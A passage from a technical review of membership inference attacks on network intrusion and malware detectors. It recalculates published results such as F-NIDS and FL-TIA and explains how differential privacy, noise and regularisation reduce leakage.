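Two of the five conditions fit detectors poorly. Training 64 large image models takes a lot of computation, but boosted trees on 40,000 flow records typically take seconds or minutes each to train, so the cost condition would exclude few attackers. The disclosure condition mainly concerns hidden facts about people, such as a diagnosis, but with a detector the sensitive fact is often that a certain file or host supplied data. Someone who holds an exact copy of an in-house program can infer this without the training set covering a whole population. Even by the review's account, membership can be a disclosure when the context is sensitive.

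The opposing view is that an audit should assume a strong attacker and protect the most vulnerable record. Aerni and colleagues argue that people whose records leak do not care whether the model also exposes 0.1% or 10% of the others. Assuming a strong attacker also helps prepare for better attacks. Carlini and colleagues warned that models that had resisted earlier attacks might fail against theirs. Differential privacy takes the same approach. As *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains, it caps the true positive rate for every record at *e*^ε × FPR + δ.

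Knolle and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this side, because they took steps to prevent overfitting and their models came within a few percentage points of published results. They also showed that an attack can need few resources. With one ready-made model and no specialised hardware, they attacked two public chest X-ray models and got AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. But the members and non-members came from different datasets, so these AUCs may partly reflect differences between the image sources, as in the earlier hospital example.

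On this evidence, Jebreel and colleagues are largely right about the typical record in a well-trained model, but rare records may still be exposed. A developer deciding whether to release a detector should first use the strongest available attack to look for exposed records. The developer can then use realistic thresholds and base rates to estimate how much an outsider could do with the leak. The medical researchers, several of whom work at the Technical University of Munich, want developers to assess the risk to each patient before releasing a model (TUM, 2026). For a detector, the equivalent would be to assess the risk to each customer or host.

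### What European and UK regulators expect

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers personal data but not anonymous information. Network flows from one person's laptop may well be personal data, so a vendor may have to show that a detector trained on them is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) told national authorities to decide this case by case. They should look for sufficient evidence that nobody could extract personal data from the model by reasonable means, and that its outputs do not relate to the people in its training data. According to the board's opinion, membership inference may be possible "in realistic scenarios".

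Slides from the European Data Protection Board's secretariat (EDPB, 2025) list resistance to membership inference among the things to check when a developer claims that a model is anonymous. The list also includes resistance to other attacks, the model's design, audits and documentation. A failed membership inference attack is therefore only part of the evidence for that claim.

Both sides of the dispute can appeal to the GDPR's standard, which considers the means "reasonably likely to be used". Jebreel and colleagues cite it to argue that the resources an attack requires matter. Dodd and colleagues cite it to support reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, a measure that focuses on the members an attacker can identify with confidence.

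The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations that train models and provide them to others to assess whether the models could reveal personal data under attack. Its guidance says that the harm depends on how revealing membership is, and that avoiding overfitting reduces the risk without eliminating it. A supplier also remains responsible for assessing leaks caused by how its clients deploy the model. In its audit toolkit, the ICO lists security measures against membership inference among the controls it expects (*Information security and integrity*).

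None of these documents sets a pass mark, such as a maximum true positive rate. The developer has to justify one, taking into account whose records are in the training set.

### What a test report must state

Jebreel and colleagues complain that published studies often omit the model's losses, the number of members found and the stability of the results. A usable report on a detector should state:

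1. what counts as one record or source, how the tester chose the members and non-members, and how the blind baseline did;
2. which attacks the tester ran, what the attacker could see, what auxiliary data the attacker had and how many shadow models they trained;
3. the detector's accuracy and average loss on training records and on held-out records;
4. the attack true positive rate at a false positive rate fixed in advance, with the raw counts and confidence intervals;
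5. how the tester set the threshold, and the false positive rate it actually produced;
6. precision at several stated base rates;
7. how much the results varied when the tester retrained the detector;
8. results for the most exposed records, and for rare attack types or malware families.

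## What tests on real detectors have found

Few membership inference tests on intrusion and malware detectors have been published. Two 2023 studies of intrusion detectors give enough figures for a reader to recalculate the results, and the main privacy finding of one disappears when this is done. Almost no published figures for malware detectors allow the same check.

### FREIDA and later work

*Demo* describes FREIDA as a working version of a framework for evaluating machine-learning detectors, with a graphical interface. In 2025, Ayoubi and colleagues extended FREIDA to cover membership inference and model extraction. Their membership inference test is the most recent one designed for intrusion detectors in general. *Accepted paper at AINA '25*, a news item from the GRIFIN research project, presents the extension as a way to make privacy evaluations rigorous and reproducible.

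Ayoubi and colleagues report that their method was effective and reliable in experiments on established datasets. This result concerns the method rather than how much detectors leak, and the abstract gives no attack success rates.

A reproducible test repeats any mistake in the split every time it runs, so anyone using such a tool should check how it handles duplicates and where it gets its non-members.

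Most work from 2026 has taken other approaches. In *Privacy-Aware Generative Augmentation for Imbalanced Intrusion Detection Using Differential Privacy*, Ha, Dang and Dinh (2026) ran a membership test on models that generate artificial flows, as Tran and colleagues had done, rather than on the detectors trained with those flows.

*Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets* (2026) tests something closer to a working detector. Unlearning means removing the influence of chosen records from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The study uses two-class XGBoost detectors on two public datasets, IoT-23 (692,080 training records from real devices) and GeNIS (2,244,934 from a simulated network). The researchers removed 0.01% of the training records and compared the result with a detector retrained without them.

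A membership test would suit this design. If unlearning works, an attack should score the removed records about the same on the unlearned detector as on the retrained one. However, 0.01% is only about 69 records in IoT-23 and 224 in GeNIS. With 69 records, the attack's measured true positive rate is uncertain by up to about 12 percentage points either way, so a convincing test would have to remove many more records or repeat the procedure with different ones.

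### F-NIDS and its noise test

de Oliveira, Gonçalves and colleagues (2023), in *F-NIDS*, ran the most detailed of the early tests. F-NIDS is an intrusion detector for networks of connected devices, and it uses federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their records. Each of 100 detection agents holds its own traffic records. In each round of training, some of the agents train the model on their own records and send the new weights to a central agent, which averages them.

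The weights can still reveal something about the training records, so the agents train with DP-SGD, which limits how far any one record can move the weights and then adds random noise to each step. The researchers wanted to know how much noise would protect the records without ruining the detector.

Their data came from NF-ToN-IoT-v2, a public dataset of flow records in the 43-entry NetFlow format. They drew 2.5 million flows at random, about 15% of the dataset, and removed the source and destination addresses. They used 80% of the flows for training and 20% for testing. The detector was a small neural network that sorted flows into benign traffic and nine types of attack.

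The researchers trained versions of the detector at nine noise levels and attacked each one in 20 test cycles. Each cycle used 100,000 members (5% of the training records) and 25,000 non-members. The attack software, from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, applies the correctness rule, which labels a record a member if the detector classifies it correctly. The researchers instead describe the attack as one that builds rules from background knowledge.

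As the noise rose from 0.1 to 21, the attack's overall accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.60 and its accuracy on members from 0.86 to 0.66. The researchers concluded that a noise level of 21 protected the detector against this attack, and chose that level for F-NIDS. But the noise also cut the detector's accuracy at separating malicious from benign traffic, from 97% to 82%.

### Recalculating the result

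The overall accuracy mixes members and non-members in a ratio of four to one. The published results table gives the accuracy on members but not on non-members, which has to be worked out. At the lowest noise level, if *x* is the accuracy on non-members,

0.72 = 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × *x*, so *x* = 0.16.

The attack therefore labeled 84% of non-members as members, compared with 86% of members, an advantage of 0.02. At a noise level of 21, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 0.36 on non-members and again an advantage of 0.02. The third and fourth columns below come from this recalculation, and de Oliveira and colleagues reported the others.

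| Noise level | Attack accuracy: overall / on members | Implied accuracy on non-members | Implied advantage | Detector's accuracy, attack or benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 / 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.69 / 0.82 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| 21 | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 55 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| 89 | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.41 | −0.03 | 0.73 |

The attack was close to guessing at every noise level. Calling every record a member would have been right 80% of the time on this mix, higher than the best overall accuracy in the table.

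Two other published results support the recalculation. The attack's F1 score, which combines its precision with the share of members it finds, matches the score expected from a mix of four members to one non-member at four of the five noise levels. The researchers also noticed that noise had little effect on the attack's precision. In the recalculation, precision stays at about 80% at every noise level, which is the share of members among the records tested.

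The change came from the detector. Under the correctness rule, the attack's accuracy on members equals the detector's accuracy on its own training records. The detector classified 86% of those records correctly at the lowest noise level and 66% at a level of 21. (These figures are lower than the 97% and 82% in the last column because the detector had to name the type of attack.) Its accuracy on non-members fell by about the same amount, from 84% to 64%. When a detector makes more mistakes, the correctness rule labels fewer records as members, whether or not they were in the training set.

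This also undermines the way the researchers chose the noise level. They wanted the detector to name the right type of traffic more than 60% of the time and the attack to be right about fewer than 65% of members. With this attack, the two limits apply to nearly the same quantity, so only a detector with a training accuracy between about 60% and 65% could meet both. The chosen noise level gives 66%, just outside that range. A perfect detector would far exceed the 65% limit, even though it would classify members and non-members equally well and so give this attack no information.

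The published figures have only two decimal places, so each recalculated advantage could be off by as much as 0.04, and 0.02 is indistinguishable from zero. With 100,000 members and 25,000 non-members, the sampling error in the advantage would be only about 0.005, so one more decimal place, or the raw counts, would have been enough to tell whether there was a small leak.

Some of the records counted as members may also never have been used in training. The published settings specify at least 10 agents in each of 10 training rounds. If each round used a random 10 of the 100 agents, about 35% of the agents would never have been picked, but their records would still have counted as members. The measured advantage would then be about two thirds of the true one. When testing a federated detector, recording which agents took part and drawing members only from their data would avoid this error.

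The noise may still have protected individual records. DP-SGD limits the influence of each training record, and a stronger attack such as LiRA might have found a leak at a noise level of 0.1 that disappeared at 21. The correctness rule found no leak even at the lowest noise level, so it could not show whether adding noise improved privacy.

A near-zero result is also unsurprising for this detector. Its network has 41 inputs, 160 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, or roughly 8,000 weights, and it was trained on 2 million records, so it has little room to memorise ordinary flows. Larger networks, or boosted trees with small leaves, could memorise more.

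### The stolen-sample test

de Oliveira and colleagues also considered a thief who breaks into one detection agent, steals its stored records and uses them to identify records held by other agents. They gave the attacker between 100 and 100,000 training records, known to be members, and trained an attack classifier with each sample. They repeated each test 20 times and state that every cycle used 100,000 members and 25,000 non-members.

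Most of the results cannot come from that mix. If four out of five records are members, an attack that correctly classifies 99% of members must correctly classify at least 79% of all records, even if it is wrong about every non-member. The overall accuracy in the top row is only 68%. The last column below gives this minimum for each row.

| Stolen records | Reported overall accuracy | Reported accuracy on members | Reported F1 score | Lowest possible overall accuracy at four to one |
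|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 50,000 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 25,000 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

Four of the six rows are impossible with the stated mix. For the smallest sample, accuracy on members is below 40% in the text but 72% in the table.

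The top row is weak evidence of a serious leak, even though the attack recognises 99% of members. Its three figures are consistent only if about two thirds of the tested records were members and the attack also labelled at least 90% of non-members as members. Its advantage would then be at most 0.1, and perhaps zero.

The bottom rows suggest what may have gone wrong. An F1 score of 0.01 with 72% of members found means that only about one in 200 "member" answers was correct, so fewer than 1% of the tested records can have been members. A test on 100 members and 25,000 non-members would fit, and the row for 1,000 stolen records likewise fits a test on 1,000 members. The number of members tested may therefore have shrunk along with the stolen sample. If the tested members were the stolen records, the attacker already knew they were members. The larger samples don't fit this explanation well,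 so it remains a guess.

From these results, the researchers recommended that each agent store between 10,000 and 25,000 records. The table gives little support for that range. Besides the inconsistencies, accuracy on members varied widely between repetitions at those sizes, with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.20. The researchers also varied only the number of records the thief had, not the number each agent trained on. Giving each agent fewer records would leave less for a thief to steal from it, but training on fewer records usually makes overfitting worse.

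### Following membership across training rounds

A federated detector keeps changing as its members add new traffic, so an attacker can try to infer when a record entered the training data as well as whether it did. Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues built an attack to infer this timing in *FL-TIA*. In their scenario, the attacker has anonymised traffic records from an attack on a company, with the timestamps removed. If the attacker can tell which training round first included the records, the round's date shows roughly when the company was under attack, and a regular pattern might show when it will be vulnerable again.

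The attacker takes part in the training as one of the clients, as the organisations or devices that train the shared model are called. The attack has five steps:

1. Obtain a small sample of real records, for example from a poorly protected device, and use it to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that learns to produce similar artificial records.
2. Insert some of the artificial records into the shared training through the malicious client. The attacker then knows for certain that these are members.
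3. Train shadow models on artificial records, and use their outputs together with the target's outputs to train an attack classifier.
4. After each new round, insert more artificial records and retrain the attack classifier, because an old one becomes less accurate as the detector changes.
5. Apply the classifiers from two rounds to the record of interest. If its estimated probability of membership rises above a threshold between them, conclude that it entered the training data in that interval.

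The researchers tested this on two datasets. They used only the normal traffic and denial-of-service attacks from NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of KDD Cup 99. The other dataset, 5G-NIDD, has more than 1.2 million records of nine traffic types from a 5G network. They took small subsets, used 70% of the records for training and 30% for testing, and divided the training records equally among 50 clients. The detector was a neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units. For the attack, they trained the GAN on 1,000 real records and trained five shadow models.

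On NSL-KDD, the attack worked best when it used both the inserted records and the shadow models. The researchers report its accuracy, precision and recall (the attack true positive rate), from which the false positive rate and advantage follow:

| Data used to train the attack classifier | Reported accuracy | Reported true positive rate | Implied false positive rate | Implied advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
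| Shadow models only | 66.7% | 64.2% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Inserted records only | 69.9% | 70.3% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Both | 79.7% | 88.1% | 25% | 0.63 |

These figures show a strong signal, unlike the F-NIDS figures, but the implied false positive rate of 25% is high. If 1% of an attacker's candidate records were members, only about 3.5% of the records the best attack flagged would be members.

The more serious limitation is that the attack was tested on artificial records that the attacker's own client had inserted, not on real flows from the other clients. The GAN's output resembled the real data in the averages and spreads of its numeric features, but the detector may still have treated artificial records differently. The attacker's client also inserted many of them, with 20,000 in the initial NSL-KDD attack and 20,000 more in each later round. A test on a random sample of real flows withheld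 from the honest clients would have shown whether the attack also works on other clients' data.

To test the timing, the researchers ran the attack on 5,000 artificial records before and after adding them to the training data. They averaged its accuracy before, when "non-member" was the correct answer, and after, when "member" was correct, so guessing would score 50%. The attack scored 67.48% on NSL-KDD, an advantage of 0.35.

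Comparing each record with itself controls for how hard that record is to classify, but the detector and the attack classifier also changed between the two measurements. If the later classifier labelled more records "member" overall, the score would rise even if it recognized the inserted records no better. Measuring a second group of artificial records at the same times, without ever inserting them, would show whether this happened.

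The 5,000 records were also added to the training data together, so an individual record might look like a member mainly because thousands of similar ones were added with it. Recognising the batch may be enough for an attacker trying to date a burst of denial-of-service traffic, but the test does not show that the attack could date a single flow.

A client in federated training normally receives only the averaged model, which reflects every client's data. So even an attacker who dates a record correctly may not know which of the 50 clients supplied it. To identify the company, the attacker would need that company's individual update or some outside information.

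The researchers then added differential privacy to the training. With epsilon at 4, the attack's score barely changed, at 67.24%. It fell to 58.69% with epsilon at 2 and 57.08% at 1, while the detector's accuracy fell from 95.72% without privacy protection to 94.64% and 94.03%. With epsilon at 0.5, the attack did no better than guessing, at 49.96%, but the detector's accuracy dropped to 84.75%. On these figures, an epsilon of 1 removed more than half of the attack's advantage over guessing and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The researchers don't report how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training, so small differences, such as the one between epsilon at 1 and 2, may be due to chance.

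Sandeepa and colleagues also describe a property inference attack, which, unlike membership inference, needs no training records. An eavesdropper captures one client's updates and estimates what share of the client's recent traffic was malicious by comparing the updated model's outputs with those of shadow models trained on known mixtures. On NSL-KDD, the estimates were typically off by about 8 percentage points when the client had trained on 1,000 records and 17 points when it had trained on 10,000. That is accurate enough to detect a jump from 20% to 80%, so a client that wants to hide when it was attacked needs to protect its updates as well as its individual records.

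### Malware: planting marks in the training data

The 2024 thesis *Membership Inference Via Backdooring In Image-Based Malware Classification* addresses how a malware author could tell whether a detector has trained on their files. Its method, however, requires changing the files before training.

The detectors in the thesis convert the bytes of each file into the pixels of a greyscale image, which a neural network classifies as malicious or benign. To run the attack, the researcher added a pattern to a small share of the malware images and placed the marked images among the benign training examples. A network trained on this data can learn to associate the pattern with "benign". The attacker later queries the detector with marked and unmarked malware images and compares the probabilities it returns. If the detector rates the marked images as noticeably more likely to be benign, the marked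 files were probably in the training data.

The researcher tried this with five standard image networks and found that marking 1% of the training data was enough. The thesis's abstract gives no true or false positive rates, so it does not show how often the method would flag a developer who had never used the marked files.

Planting a mark differs from the tests described so far. An ordinary membership inference attack looks for signs that the detector has memorised an unaltered record. A planted mark is a pattern shared by many files, and the detector learns it as it would any other useful feature. The test can therefore work on a detector that has memorised no single file, and reducing overfitting may do little to prevent it. A positive result shows only that the detector trained on some of the marked files, not which ones.

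The attacker must also mark files before the detector's developer obtains them. A company that suspects its antivirus vendor of training on uploaded files could mark its future uploads, but it could learn nothing this way about files the vendor already has.

Marking 1% of the training files would also be hard for an outsider, and an author with a single new sample could not do it. In a training set of 40,000 files, 1% is 400 marked files. In one the size of EMBER2024, which has 3.2 million files, it would be 32,000.

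Getting malware labelled as benign may be harder still. Under the EMBER2024 labelling rules, marked malware would be labelled malicious or discarded if even one antivirus product recognised it on the later scan. The author would also have to change the file's bytes to add the mark without breaking the program, which is much harder than adding a pattern to an image.

A fair test should compare the mark with other patterns, because some patterns might make any detector more likely to label a file benign. The tester could create 1,000 random patterns, plant one and keep the other 999 unused. If the detector had not trained on the marked files, the planted pattern would have only a one in 1,000 chance of producing the largest effect. The tester would then know the chance of a false accusation, as when a record is compared with a random held-out sample.

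Aerni and colleagues recommend canaries for estimating a detector's worst leak, while marks are better suited to finding out whether someone used a collection of files without permission.

### A detector with a defence but no attack

Amjath and Henna's *Differential Privacy Preservation for Graph-based Federated Learning under Malware Attacks* presents a malware detector, DP-DotGAT, as a defence against membership inference. The detector represents each Android app as a call graph, which shows which functions call which others, and describes each function by the system services it uses and the low-level instructions it contains. A neural network designed for graphs then classifies the app.

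The dataset contains 2,500 apps, with 500 each of adware, banking malware, riskware, SMS malware and benign apps. The researchers shuffled them and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. They describe a seven-step shadow-model attack that starts with joining the network and ends with classifying records as members or non-members of the training set. They then train the detector with DP-SGD to resist the attack.

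The published results cover only how well the detector classifies apps. Without differential privacy, it was 90.04% accurate. With it, accuracy was 70.44% at an epsilon of 5, about 80% at 12 and 92.22% at 20. The researchers recommend an epsilon between 12 and 18 as a reasonable balance between accuracy and privacy. They report no attack against either version of the detector, so their privacy claim depends entirely on the formal guarantee of differential privacy.

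That guarantee is very loose at the recommended settings. With an epsilon of 12, it allows an attack a true positive rate of about 163,000 times its false positive rate, plus delta, so it limits the attack only when fewer than about one non-member in 163,000 is wrongly flagged. With an epsilon of 18, the figure is one in 66 million. The actual leak could be far smaller, but someone would have to attack the detector to find out. An epsilon of 5 gives a more meaningful limit, since an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% could find at most about 15% of members, ignoring delta. However, with an epsilon of 5 the detector misclassified about three apps in ten.

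The accuracy figures also need careful reading. Malware and other unwanted apps make up 80% of the dataset. If the detector's task was only to separate them from benign apps, calling every app malicious would be about 80% accurate, as good as the detector at an epsilon of 12. At an epsilon of 20, the detector appeared to do better than the unprotected one, but the difference was about 11 of the 500 test apps and could be chance. The researchers attribute it to the noise discouraging overfitting, which is possible, but one split of a small dataset cannot show it.

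### How much is known about malware detectors

Massidda and colleagues show how researchers tend to handle the risk. Their review of Android malware detectors marks every method that uses machine learning, including the federated ones, as exposed to attacks on its training data. They inferred this from how the methods work and their lack of any specific protection, without attacking any of them. They then leave membership inference out of their own privacy-focused design because they are concerned with how a detector collects and processes data.

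The review lists the one signature-based detector as free of this risk, but the simplest kind of signature does carry it. Some products compare a file's hash with a list of known malware. If such a product flags a file but stops flagging it after a one-byte change that doesn't affect what the program does, the original was almost certainly on the list. A malware author can learn this from two verdicts, without scores or shadow models. Many products combine signatures with learned models, so a malware author may find it easier to learn whether the vendor has a sample than whether the detector was trained on it.

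Research on related models fills only part of the gap. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* considers attacks that use a model's raw outputs, confidence, loss and internal representations, but the target models detect security flaws in source code, not malware. Preen and Smith ran LiRA tests on the right kind of algorithm, two-class boosted trees, but mostly with medical records.

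No published study appears to have run LiRA or RMIA on a malware detector, with members and non-members split at random, and reported how many members the attack finds at a low false positive rate. The lack of such a test does not show that malware detectors are safe. The public datasets and attack code needed to run one already exist.

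## How to reduce leakage and test again

If a test finds a leak, the developer can change the training data, the training method or what the detector returns to users. Many of these changes add random noise, and differential privacy is the standard way to state how much protection the noise gives.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised computation, such as training a detector with noise. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one record. The computation *M* has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

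Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

When ε is near zero, *e*^ε is close to 1, so one record barely changes the probability of any result. The second parameter, δ, allows a small exception. Both Chu et al. and Ha et al. set δ to 0.00001.

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let *D* contain the record in question and *D*′ lack it. The attacker looks at the trained detector and answers "member" or "non-member". If *S* is the set of detectors that lead to the answer "member", the probability on the left is the attack true positive rate (TPR) for that record, and the one on the right is the attack false positive rate (FPR). Therefore

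TPR ≤ *e*^ε × FPR + δ.

This works for any set *S*, so the limit covers attacks not yet invented, even if the attacker knows every other training record. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit, 1 − FPR ≤ *e*^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ. If δ is 0, the two limits together cap balanced attack accuracy at *e*^ε / (1 + *e*^ε).

| Epsilon | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest precision at that FPR and a base rate of 1% | Highest balanced attack accuracy |
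|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 1.6% | 62% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 91% | almost 100% |

At an epsilon of 12, the low end of the range recommended for DP-DotGAT, the limit is useless at this false positive rate.

The table applies only if the guarantee and the test are defined for the same change to the training data. Ha and colleagues define the change as adding or removing one flow, so swapping one flow for another counts as two changes and doubles epsilon. The guarantee is also weaker for a source with many flows. For example, an epsilon of 0.01 per flow could become 4 for a laptop that supplied 400 flows.

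Testers can also use the limit in reverse to calculate a minimum epsilon from an attack's results, as *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) points out. An attack that finds 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% implies an epsilon of at least ln(0.05 / 0.001), or about 3.9. If the developer had claimed an epsilon of 1, either the training code or the test would contain a mistake.

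### Noise on the features

Adding noise to the records works with any kind of detector, including boosted trees. HierarchicalDP, the defence in *A Membership Inference and Adversarial Attack Defense Framework for Network Traffic Classifiers* (2024), sorts a flow's features into security levels and adds a different amount of noise at each level. In tests on two traffic datasets and four types of model, it cut the attack's success rate from 64.9% to 54.4%, while the detectors' accuracy changed by at most 4.2%. If half the tested records were members, the attack's advantage fell from 0.30 to 0.09. The defence leaves the model unchanged, so it does not slow the detector.

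A small change in accuracy can hide the loss of a whole attack type. Homayoun (2026), in *Differential Privacy for Security Telemetry*, trained random forests on noisy flow records and measured detection separately for each type. On UNSW-NB15, a public intrusion dataset, overall accuracy stayed fairly high, but the detectors missed every attack in the rarest classes at every epsilon from 0.1 to 10, in all ten runs. On CICIDS2017, common attacks such as port scans remained fairly easy to detect, but detection of botnet traffic, web attacks and password guessing fell sharply, in some cases almost to zero at low epsilons. Botnet flows made up 0.23% of that dataset, so missing all of them would lower accuracy by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

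The amount of noise helps explain this. Homayoun scaled each feature to run from 0 to 1, added Laplace noise with an average size of 1/ε, and moved any value outside the range back to 0 or 1. At ε = 1, the average noise is as large as the feature's whole range, and at least 60% of values end up at 0 or 1. At ε = 10, the average noise is still a tenth of the range, which can be a lot for features such as byte counts, where a few huge flows determine the maximum and most values are close to 0.

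The experiment probably overstates how much the noise would worsen the performance of a detector tuned to cope with it. Homayoun kept the model's settings fixed and added noise only to the training data, so the forests were trained on distorted flows and then tested on clean ones. However, the stated epsilon applies to each feature separately. With 40 features at an epsilon of 1 each, the simplest calculation gives a total of 40 for the record, so the protection is much weaker than an epsilon of 1 for the whole record. Homayoun ran no membership inference attack, so the study does not measure how much the noise reduces leakage.

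### Artificial traffic

A developer can also train a generator on the real records and then train the detector only on the generator's output. This output may still leak information about the real records if the generator has memorised parts of them. Training the generator with differential privacy can limit this leakage. Further processing of the output cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, so a detector trained only on that output has the same protection, whatever its algorithm.

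Chu and colleagues tested three traffic generators with and without differential privacy. For each generator and type of traffic, they used 2,500 captures as members and 2,500 from the same random pool as non-members. They trained ten shadow models in each case, and trained new ones for each of four epsilons: 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 4. The results differed by generator:

| Generator | How it represents traffic | Balanced attack accuracy without differential privacy | With epsilon at 0.1 |
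|---|---|---|---|
| NetSSM | Sequence of bytes | 90–98% | 50–51% |
| NetDiffusion | Image | about 50% | about 50% |
| NetShare | Table of header fields | 87–98% | 90–99% |

Chu and colleagues list these figures for NetSSM and NetShare as recall, but the figures are consistent with the reported precision and false positive rates only if they are averages over members and non-members.

Differential privacy clearly helped NetSSM, and the attack was no better than guessing even at an epsilon of 4. The NetDiffusion result doesn't show whether differential privacy helped, because the attack failed even without it. NetDiffusion's training images are mostly one fixed colour and contain little that distinguishes one capture from another.

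With an epsilon of 0.1 and a δ of 0.00001, no attack can exceed a balanced accuracy of about 52.5%, so the NetShare result should be impossible. The training procedure explains it better than mode collapse, the cause given by Chu and colleagues. In mode collapse, a generator produces only a few common patterns, but the limit still applies. They started from a NetShare model already trained without noise, and used differential privacy only for ten more passes through the data. If the earlier training used the same captures, the guarantee did not cover what the model had already memorised. Developers should therefore turn on differential privacy before training on any private data.

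Artificial traffic also has to be good enough to train on. Classifiers trained on NetSSM's output identified a computer's operating system perfectly, with or without differential privacy, but they did little better than guessing at telling video-call apps apart. A classifier trained on real traffic was 76% accurate at that task.

The attack by Tran and colleagues found between 0% and 88% of members, depending on the generator and dataset. This result and their tests of defences on NetSSM need caution because the non-members came from different types of traffic than the members. Adding noise to selected header fields changed the attack's true positive rate by between −3 and +7 percentage points. Masking or replacing network addresses lowered it by 14 to 38 points when the generator produced single flows, but made classifiers trained on the output 4 to 11 points less accurate. When the generator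 produced captures of many flows, two of the three masking methods had little effect.

Adding noise to only a few fields leaves the rest of each record unchanged, so it gives no privacy guarantee for the whole record. Chu and colleagues instead added noise throughout the training of the same generator, and their attack failed. The two studies used different data and attacks, but their results suggest that adding noise during training is safer.

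In August 2026, Ha and colleagues published a test of two other generators on CICIDS2017. The attack's AUC was between 0.487 and 0.514 with differential privacy and also close to 0.5 without it, so the test could not show whether privacy training helped. Ha and colleagues recommend stronger attacks and a positive control, which is a model known to leak. For example, a tester could train a generator on a few hundred flows for far too long. If the attack fails even on that generator, its failure on the real one is almost no evidence that the real one doesn't leak.

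The detectors also trained on real flows, with the artificial ones added to make rare attacks more common in the training data. The differential privacy guarantee therefore covered the generators but not the detectors. A developer who wants a private detector would have to leave out the real flows or train the detector itself with differential privacy.

### Regularisation

Regularisation discourages a model from fitting individual records too closely. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* lists three common methods for neural networks. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, weight decay penalises large weights, and early stopping ends training when results on separate validation data stop improving. For tree-based detectors, the equivalents are shallower trees, fewer trees and larger leaves, which Preen and Smith linked to lower risk.

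Regularisation is usually the easiest defence to try first, and it can make a detector more accurate as well as less leaky. In experiments by Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, it did both for an image classifier but reduced accuracy somewhat on shopping records. Too much regularisation may stop a detector from learning small malware families at all.

Regularisation doesn't guarantee privacy, and it may improve the average result while leaving a few records exposed. Aerni and colleagues tested five defences without formal guarantees, and none protected the most vulnerable records once the researchers adapted the attack to the defence. Well-tuned differentially private training gave better privacy at similar accuracy.

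### Differentially private gradient descent

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss. DP-SGD, the private version that F-NIDS used, adds clipping and noise:

1. Draw a random batch of training records.
2. Compute a separate gradient *g* for each record.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length *C* by multiplying it by min(1, *C* / length of *g*). With *C* = 1, a gradient of length 8 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction.
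4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × *C* to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.
6. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen epsilon.

Each record's gradient must be clipped before the gradients are combined. Ha and colleagues point out that clipping the batch's total does not give the same control over a single record. Batch normalisation, a common component of neural networks, causes a similar problem because it makes each record's output depend on the others in the batch. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes private models that instead use layer normalisation, which treats each record separately.

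A lower epsilon needs much more noise. Ha and colleagues trained for 960 steps with *C* = 1, using about one record in 24 at each step. They needed a σ of 1.1 for an epsilon of 8, 5.4 for an epsilon of 1 and 10 for an epsilon of 0.5.

Detection of rare attacks suffers most from this noise. If 200 flows in a batch share a pattern, then with *C* = 1 they can move the sum by up to 200 in one direction, far more than noise with a standard deviation of 5.4. Two flows from a rare attack can move it by at most 2. The noise partly cancels out over many steps, but the detector still gets much less signal from the rare attack.

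*Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that combining privacy noise with robust aggregation during training disproportionately harmed detection of rare attacks. Robust aggregation protects a shared model from sabotage by limiting the influence of unusual updates. Poor tuning caused part of the apparent collapse, but some of the loss remained for the rarest attacks even after the researchers tuned training for each epsilon.

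Ha and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained detectors with flows from one of their private generators. XGBoost missed every infiltration attack and caught only 16% of password-guessing attacks, although its overall accuracy was at least 97.5%. When trained with flows from a non-private generator of the same design, it caught 71% of infiltration attacks and 79% of password-guessing attacks. The choice of detector mattered too, since a random forest trained with the private generator's flows caught 86% and 100%. The results were the same at epsilons from 0.5 to 8, which suggests that the amount of noise was not the only cause. The infiltration figures are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven test flows.

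Published attacks on models trained with DP-SGD mostly perform far worse than the formal limit allows. *DIME* (2026) trained image generators on 1,000 photographs of faces at epsilons of 1, 4 and 10. Five attacks performed close to random guessing at all three, although an epsilon of 10 permits almost perfect attacks in theory. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, DP-SGD more than halved the share of members identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but 3.26% were still identified.

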